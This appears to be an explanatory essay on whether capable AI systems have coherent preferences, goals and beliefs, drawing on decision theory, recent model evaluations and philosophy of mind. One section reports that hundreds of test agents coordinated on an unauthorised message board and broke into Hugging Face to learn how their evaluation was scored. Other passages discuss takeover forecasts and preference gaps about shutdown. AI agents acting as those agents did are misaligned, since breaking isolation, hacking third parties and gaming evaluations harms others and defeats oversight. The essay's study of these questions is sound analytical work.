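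The same reasoning applies to money pumps. A customer who pays an airline to fly her to Paris and then pays again to fly back hasn't been exploited if she wanted a holiday. The agent with the fruit might also enjoy trading. We can say that it lost three cents for nothing only if we know that it cares about fruit and money, and the axioms don't restrict what an agent cares about.

Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but thinks it still makes some behaviour more likely. Behaviour also isn't the only evidence of what an agent wants. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple is likely to drive off once they settle their argument.

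In a more realistic example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 a week more than at the start and can't go to the morning classes. Some utility function fits these choices. But if the program was built to get good memberships and save money, the program, its designers or its user has a reason to fix this behavior.

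AI Impacts adds that an agent can fix itself only if it detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make a fix worthwhile, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Designers can also fix the inconsistency from outside, and competition may remove systems that waste resources. Grace expects these pressures to leave an agent with roughly its original goals, pursued with less waste, rather than unrelated new ones. She doesn't know how strong the pressures are, and humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years under them.

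*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. The most likely connection is training. Developers commonly reward a system for results, such as a program that passes its tests, and a system that keeps returning to where it started gets fewer results. This is a good reason to expect AI to pursue outcomes with some coherence, but it comes from how companies build AI, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem adds little to it.

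### Are the mistakes consistent?

If these pressures are strong, more capable models should fail in more consistent ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into bias and variance, which here means variation between attempts, and defined

$\text{error-incoherence} = \dfrac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i)}$

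where the sums run over the questions. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, all of its error comes from variation.

One of their tasks was fixing faults in real software, which they scored by whether the repaired code passed a set of tests. For a single test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the measure works like this:

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
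|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Error-incoherence describes what a model's errors are like rather than how many it makes. For a single test, it equals the pass rate. A model that nearly always passes therefore scores as highly incoherent, because its rare failures are not its usual behaviour.

The researchers also used questions about risky AI behaviour and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities of the answers. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In every case, error-incoherence was higher on the questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

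Those questions also tend to be harder, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question at that question's median length, and the attempts at each software task at that task's median number of actions. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same average accuracy. Length therefore predicts inconsistency even when the task stays the same, though this doesn't prove that length causes it, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

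Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. They seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

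Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence. When the researchers combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the software example, averaging four attempts by the model with a 50% pass rate would cut its variance from 0.25 to about 0.06 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. But an agent can't average repeated attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an email. Telling models to think for longer also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

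Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A LessWrong writer, RobertM, objected in February 2026 that the paper overstates its case and could lead readers to confuse a narrow technical sense of "incoherence" with the ordinary one. The objection seems right. A model that gives five different wrong answers to a chemistry question may simply lack the knowledge to answer it, and its inconsistency is not evidence of how it would pursue a goal. Inconsistent behavior can also serve a stable aim, as when a burglar tries a different window every night.

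Hägele and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their measure requires a correct answer for comparison, so for open-ended safety questions they could report only how much the answers varied. They didn't investigate why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. They also believe that none of their tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve if training does reward the wrong thing. The experiments didn't cover that case, which is the one that people who fear misaligned AI care about most.

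### Do models have consistent preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing the axioms in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using several hundred outcomes, and fitted a utility to each. In their statistical model, an outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and some random variation $\sigma_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

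$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by as much as the combined variation in the denominator, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles like the one with the fruit were also rarer in larger models. They made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. The value that larger models put on a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

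These results support Grace's view that capable systems move towards coherence, at least in what they choose when asked. They can't settle the dispute about completeness, because a model that must answer A or B can't express a gap. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. Thornley's extra dollar would be a better test. If the dollar reliably changes the answer, the model was indifferent, but if it doesn't, the model may have a gap or may just pick whichever option comes first.

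Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences models express in surveys can change a great deal with the format of the question, and that a narrow set of experiments can make those preferences look more stable than they are. A utility function fitted to a model's answers may therefore describe only how the model responds to one kind of questionnaire. It would be better evidence of a goal if it also predicted what the model does when it has tools and a long task.

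### Hundreds of agents with one aim

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

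This is hard to describe as a random accident. The agents shared an aim, kept to it through many steps and built on each other's work. But roughly 500 of the agents on the board apparently didn't join. If we count joining as the error, about 58% of the agents erred, and the formula for a single test gives an error-incoherence of about 0.42. The break-in happened even though variance made up almost half of the error.

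The case shows that a group of agents can pursue a harmful aim effectively without each agent being very consistent. It doesn't show that the agents had complete preferences, or any preferences beyond the evaluation. It also doesn't refute *The Hot Mess of AI*, which measured how errors divide on average and didn't claim that coordinated failures never happen.

### What a forecast of danger needs

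Coherent preferences, persistent goals and competence are separate properties. Under Shah's construction, the twitching creature has perfectly coherent preferences but threatens nobody. A person who has spent twenty years trying to win a seat in parliament has a persistent goal, even if they fail Allais's test and can't choose between an egg and a wedding album. A chess program is extremely competent, but any goal it has ends with the game.

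A forecast that an AI will deliberately take power assumes that the AI has a goal that lasts long enough to do damage, that it is competent enough to overcome resistance, and that its goal conflicts with what people want. The forecast doesn't assume that the AI's preferences satisfy completeness, independence or continuity. An agent could leave thousands of pairs of outcomes unranked and still strongly prefer more computers to fewer. So Thornley's objection removes one argument for expecting dangerous goals, but it doesn't show that such goals are unlikely. A forecast of accidents requires even fewer assumptions, because a system that controls a power station can cause a disaster with one inconsistent decision.

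Coherence still matters for some dangers. Inconsistency wastes effort, so a more coherent system can be better at reaching whatever goal it has. Whether people can stop a system could also depend on whether it has a gap in its preferences about being switched off.

The claim that a sufficiently advanced AI will be a perfectly consistent maximiser is therefore too strong. Its beliefs can't be perfect, because no finite reasoner can find all the contradictions among them, and no computer can run an ideal agent like AIXI. Its preferences may have gaps, since a gap need not leave it worse off. If we allow any utility function, even a creature that only twitches counts as a maximiser, so we can't use the claim to predict anything.

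It is more plausible that AI systems will lose the inconsistencies that are expensive and easy to notice, but not necessarily the others. A trading program that keeps buying and selling the same shares at a loss will cost its owner money every day, so somebody will fix it or switch it off. But a bridge-design program with no settled preference between two equally safe designs can stay that way for years.

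## Whether having a mind requires being rational

Several philosophers have argued that a thing must be at least partly rational to have a mind. A bridge-design program can leave some of its preferences unsettled and still do its job, but if nearly all of a system's answers and choices conflicted, it would be odd to say it had any preferences or beliefs. These philosophers disagree about how rational a thing must be to have a mind, and about why rationality is required.

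### Logic as the rules of thinking

The philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that regulate an activity from rules that create one. Someone who ignores every traffic law is still driving, but someone who moves chess pieces wherever they like and doesn't care when others object isn't playing chess.

On one view, logic is to thinking what the rules of chess are to chess. Kant called the rules of logic absolutely necessary for any use of the understanding, and Frege wrote that they prescribe how one should think "if one is to think at all". John MacFarlane reads this tradition as holding that an activity counts as thinking only if the laws of logic are a standard for assessing it.

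A thinker can break the rules of logic and still be a thinker, just as a chess player who moves a bishop wrongly by mistake is still playing chess if she takes the move back when someone points it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar test from William Taschek, a philosopher who writes about Frege. Under this test, thinkers must be able to recognise logical mistakes, in their own reasoning and other people's, when they are sincere and reflective, perhaps after a hint. They don't have to be able to state the rule that was broken.

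The view gives logic a special place that it may not deserve. Someone who insisted that a ball was red but had no colour would be as hard to understand as someone who broke a rule of logic. So if there are standards that apply to every thinker, they probably include more than logic.

### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by asking how anyone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. A linguist can observe which sentences the speaker accepts, and when. But whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, and the linguist knows neither.

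In 1973, Davidson proposed interpreting a speaker by assuming that their beliefs are mostly true and consistent, and working out what their words mean from there. He thought people do this even with speakers of their own language. Suppose a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat similar to a yawl, sails past in plain view, and a companion with good eyesight admires the "yawl". The best explanation may be that he uses the word differently.

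Davidson thought this *principle of charity* was unavoidable. If a translation makes the speaker wrong about nearly everything to do with boats, there is little reason to think she is talking about boats. If it has her constantly accepting obvious contradictions, the translation is probably bad. He also held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what someone believes. It follows that nobody's beliefs could be mostly irrational, because no interpreter could find such beliefs.

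The last step is the most doubtful, since a creature might have beliefs that nobody could work out. Charity can also go too far. In a 1973 example by the philosopher Richard Grandy, Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man with a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Interpreting Paul charitably would mean taking his remark as a true statement about the man in the garden, but it is much more sensible to think that he made a mistake anybody might have made. Grandy therefore proposed interpreting people as similar to ourselves, including in the mistakes we make.

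Davidson's interpreter sees only behaviour. David Lewis replied in 1974 that an interpreter should be allowed all the physical facts about a person, including those about the brain. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that interpreting people from all these facts was never realistic, but that interpreting AI this way is more realistic because researchers can record nearly everything a program computes.

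### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett held that anything has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be reliably predicted by assuming that it has them and acts on them rationally. He called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. For example, someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will pick a good move. Dennett was willing to say that even thermostats have beliefs and desires, in a very limited sense.

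The stance depends on assuming rationality, so it works poorly when people make mistakes. Stephen Stich, who had also argued against Cohen's defence of human reasoning, described a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass and gives a customer 11 cents change from a quarter instead of 13. An ideally rational seller wouldn't do that. Stich thought the boy plainly had some false belief, perhaps about the coins or about subtraction. Dennett accepted that the stance stops working at such points, and thought there might be no exact fact about which false belief the boy had.

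This is easier to accept given that the boy may never have thought "25 minus 12 is 11", and if nobody asks him about it, his behavior may fit several other beliefs equally well.

### Some of the inferences, some of the time

Christopher Cherniak objected that nobody could have beliefs if having them required ideal rationality. But requiring no rationality at all would be just as bad, because if people never acted on their beliefs or drew conclusions from them, knowing that a driver believes the bridge has collapsed wouldn't help us predict whether she will stop.

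In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak proposed a condition between perfect rationality and no rationality. A believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and it must sometimes get rid of some of its inconsistencies.

Cherniak's example is a man who knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand is burning. He doesn't want to die, but he holds the match over a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. We still take him to have both beliefs. People can think about only a small part of what they know at any one time, and he fails to bring the two beliefs together.

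David Lewis described a milder case of his own. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this as *fragmentation*, meaning that his beliefs came in separate sets, each consistent, and that different situations called up different sets.

The word "some" in Cherniak's condition is vague, and the condition doesn't require a thinker to find the same inferences easy that people do. A machine that proves deep theorems but gets a simple question about Ann wrong could satisfy it.

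Stich thought even this condition was less important than it looked. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he argued that we describe others as having beliefs when their minds work enough like ours. If we considered a series of creatures, each reasoning slightly worse than the one before, we would at some point stop using the word "belief". That point would depend on who was judging and why, and it need not mark any important change in the creatures. A creature beyond it could still have inner states that guide its behaviour and do much of what beliefs do.

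This seems right about the boundary. Cherniak could still answer that the condition is useful in practice, because describing a creature in terms of beliefs stops helping to predict its behaviour at roughly the point where the creature stops making any of the expected inferences.

### One model and two answers

Suppose someone tells a language model that Ann is in the museum or at the concert, and that she isn't in the museum. Asked where she is, the model answers that she is at the concert. In a new conversation, the person writes that Ann is at the concert unless she is in the museum, and that she isn't in the museum. Asked whether Ann could be at home, the model answers yes. These premises are equivalent to the first ones, so the second answer is wrong.

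| View | What matters | Does the model believe that Ann is at the concert? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic as the rules of thinking | Whether it can recognise its mistake | Yes if it can, no if it can't |
| Davidson | Whether its words and behaviour as a whole make sense | Yes, if the error is isolated and its words are connected to the world |
| Dennett | Whether the belief helps to predict what it does | Yes for the first wording, perhaps no exact answer for the second |
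| Cherniak | Whether it makes some of the appropriate inferences | Yes, but the belief is fragmented |
| Stich | How far it resembles us | It depends on why one is asking |

Taschek's test is harder to run on a model than on a person, since a model may withdraw a wrong answer only because the user questioned it. The user should therefore question right answers too. If the model also withdraws those, it is responding to the questioning rather than to logic.

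A charitable interpreter would first check whether the model misunderstands "unless" by trying the word in other sentences. But Davidson argued in 1990 that typed answers alone can't show that a machine means anything by its words, because an interpreter has to see how the machine uses them in dealing with things in the world.

Grandy's advice to expect human mistakes is also risky when applied to a model. A person who gets the second question wrong has probably misread it or lost concentration, but a model may have made a kind of mistake that people never make.

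### Evidence of belief in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether language models have inner states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence for such inner states.

One of their main examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a second program to guess from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. This program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Chalmers adds that when the researchers changed the activity to match a different board, the network chose moves that suited the new board, so it used the information about the board as well as containing it.

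The evidence about action is weaker. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change of wording can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes.

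If each conversation is a separate agent, the model's two answers about Ann don't conflict, any more than two people's answers would. But this reply doesn't help if the model gives both answers in the same conversation. The second reply fits the example badly, because the user has no obvious wish to hear that Ann is at home.

Programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, look more like agents with plans. Goldstein and Levinstein still see difficulties, because users set these programs' goals and training may give the programs a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority. They also mention that each session starts with no information from earlier ones, but this is no longer true of every system. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes agents that keep stored information from one session to the next.

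In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how stable models are, using 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment scored higher. For each case they asked a model 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. From some of the answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, which they treated as the model's degree of belief and used to predict the other answers.

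Some of the questions were equivalent. A bet that wins $r$ points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't is worth taking when

$p > \dfrac{1}{r+1}$

where $p$ is the probability of the event. A model offered 2 points should therefore bet if it thinks the event more than one-third likely. It should do the same if told to act above a threshold of one-third, or told that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

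For the most capable models, the single number alone correctly ordered pairs of cases about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked much less well for weaker models, which often required a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder allowed only simple links between the number and the answers, such as a higher number making a bet more likely. Without such limits, one number could encode any behaviour, just as some utility function fits a creature that only twitches. An interpretation is evidence of belief only if it could have failed to fit the behaviour.

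They also found some support for the idea that beliefs belong to conversations. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. The instances of a model share many beliefs, but an instance's beliefs can also change as it writes.

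### Sceptical replies

Anyone who shares Dennett's view should probably accept that the strongest models have beliefs, at least about questions like these. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that the better models become at imitating human language, the more easily people see them as human, and that using words like "believes" and "knows" to describe them makes this worse. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's words have meaning only within a kind of make-believe.

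These last two arguments are about words. Someone who reads a French sentence aloud without understanding it still has beliefs, so even if a model's words were meaningless, that wouldn't show that it believes nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about intentions is more relevant, but whether models have intentions is a large part of the dispute.

Chalmers avoids some of the dispute by defining notions weaker than belief and desire. A thermostat set to 70 degrees in a room at 60 represents one temperature and aims at another, even if it has no mind. The abstract of his *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University describes language models as having at least "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes something if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it is one.

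Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that on Chalmers's view, ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' remarks into questions, would quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real beliefs and desires. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, likewise argues that theories based on interpretation attribute mental states to too many machines. Attributing quasi-beliefs to a program is enough to predict what it will do next, but it can't settle whether anyone should care what happens to the program.

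*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to older disagreements about what language and thought are. More test results alone won't resolve those disagreements, but they can show what each theory implies about a particular model.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that sensible behaviour is never enough for intelligence. Its programmers write out and store every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

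This machine would answer both questions about Ann correctly. If someone challenged its answers, it would defend them as well as its programmers could. It would pass Taschek's test, and someone taking the intentional stance could predict its behaviour very well. But it would never combine two premises. Its programmers did all the reasoning, and Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster.

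Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation had 1,000 words and only ten sensible choices for each, there would be $10^{1000}$ conversations to store, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A defender of Dennett can fairly reply that any machine we could actually meet must do something cleverer, so good behaviour is still excellent evidence of intelligence. But Block was asking what intelligence *is*, and the example does seem to show that it depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

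A language model can't be Block's machine, because even a trillion stored numbers are far too few to hold a reply for every possible conversation. It could still have memorised the answers to many familiar questions. One way to check is to test a model on cases left out of its training, as researchers did with the Othello network. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they removed every game that began with one of the four from the training data. The network played those games just as well as the others.

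Goldstein and Levinstein cite another small network that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After much more training, it did well on new sums too. Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside the network and found that it had learned a general method and then dropped what it had memorised. So a network can start out a little like Block's machine and lose that resemblance with more training.

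### Reasoning, believing and feeling

Logic tests are most relevant to whether a system reasons. Block's machine shows that even perfect scores aren't conclusive, but success on unfamiliar problems, together with evidence about how the system reached its answers, is about the strongest evidence possible. Reasoning needn't involve beliefs. Kempt and Lavie hold that models can reason even though they don't know or understand anything in the demanding sense that requires mental states.

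Whether a system has beliefs and desires depends more on whether its answers and actions fit together than on whether its logic is good. Someone who always takes "all A are B" to mean that all B are A reasons badly, but we can easily work out what they believe and predict what they will do. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts only valid steps, but it has no beliefs about where anyone is and does nothing to find out.

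Chalmers suggests that the principle essential to having beliefs and desires is that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants. A model could satisfy this principle while making plenty of logical mistakes, as people do, or fail to satisfy it despite getting every syllogism right.

Skill at logic is poor evidence of consciousness, so a model's logical errors and successes don't show whether the model is conscious. A newborn baby can feel pain but can't follow an argument, while a pocket calculator does faultless arithmetic and presumably feels nothing. Chalmers thinks consciousness is also harder to detect than belief, because even someone who knew all of a system's computations couldn't tell whether it was conscious without a scientific theory of which processes are conscious.

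Some philosophers think that what someone believes depends partly on their conscious experience. If they are right, questions about a model's beliefs aren't entirely separate from questions about its consciousness, and no behavioural test can fully settle whether it has beliefs.

### Who counts morally

Something has *moral status* if how others treat it matters for its own sake. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. On this account, moral status depends on *sentience*, the capacity for good or bad experiences.

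Kant based moral status on rational agency. He argued that beings with reason can set their own goals and ask whether they ought to act on them, so others may not treat them merely as tools. He thought that beings without reason were things, and that cruelty to animals is wrong mainly because it makes people crueller to one another.

Babies are a problem for Kant's account because they can't yet act on reasons. Some of Kant's followers appeal to what babies will become. Others, such as Christine Korsgaard, argue that rational beings also have duties to animals for the animals' own sake.

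A being that thinks but has no good or bad feelings is a problem for the sentience account. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers imagines Vulcans, named after the logical aliens in *Star Trek*, who are conscious but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would plainly be wrong to kill one for a trivial reason. If he's right, suffering isn't all that matters morally. But his Vulcans are conscious, so the case doesn't show that an unconscious reasoner would have moral status.

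Another possibility is that frustrating a being's desires is enough to harm it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of theories, language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs and desires. People might then be able to harm such a program even if it felt nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein note that harm may also require consciousness. Opening a window can frustrate a thermostat's goal without wronging it, which suggests that harm requires more than having a goal.

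Even on Kant's account, a logic test would be a poor measure of moral status. Most people fail Wason's card task, and nobody concludes that they matter less. Kant bases moral status on the ability to act on reasons, including moral ones, and a puzzle about cards hardly tests that. A mouse can't do the puzzle either, but it can suffer, which is enough for moral status on Bentham's account. Lean never accepts an invalid step, but as far as anyone can tell it neither feels anything nor sets itself goals, so it has no moral status on either account.
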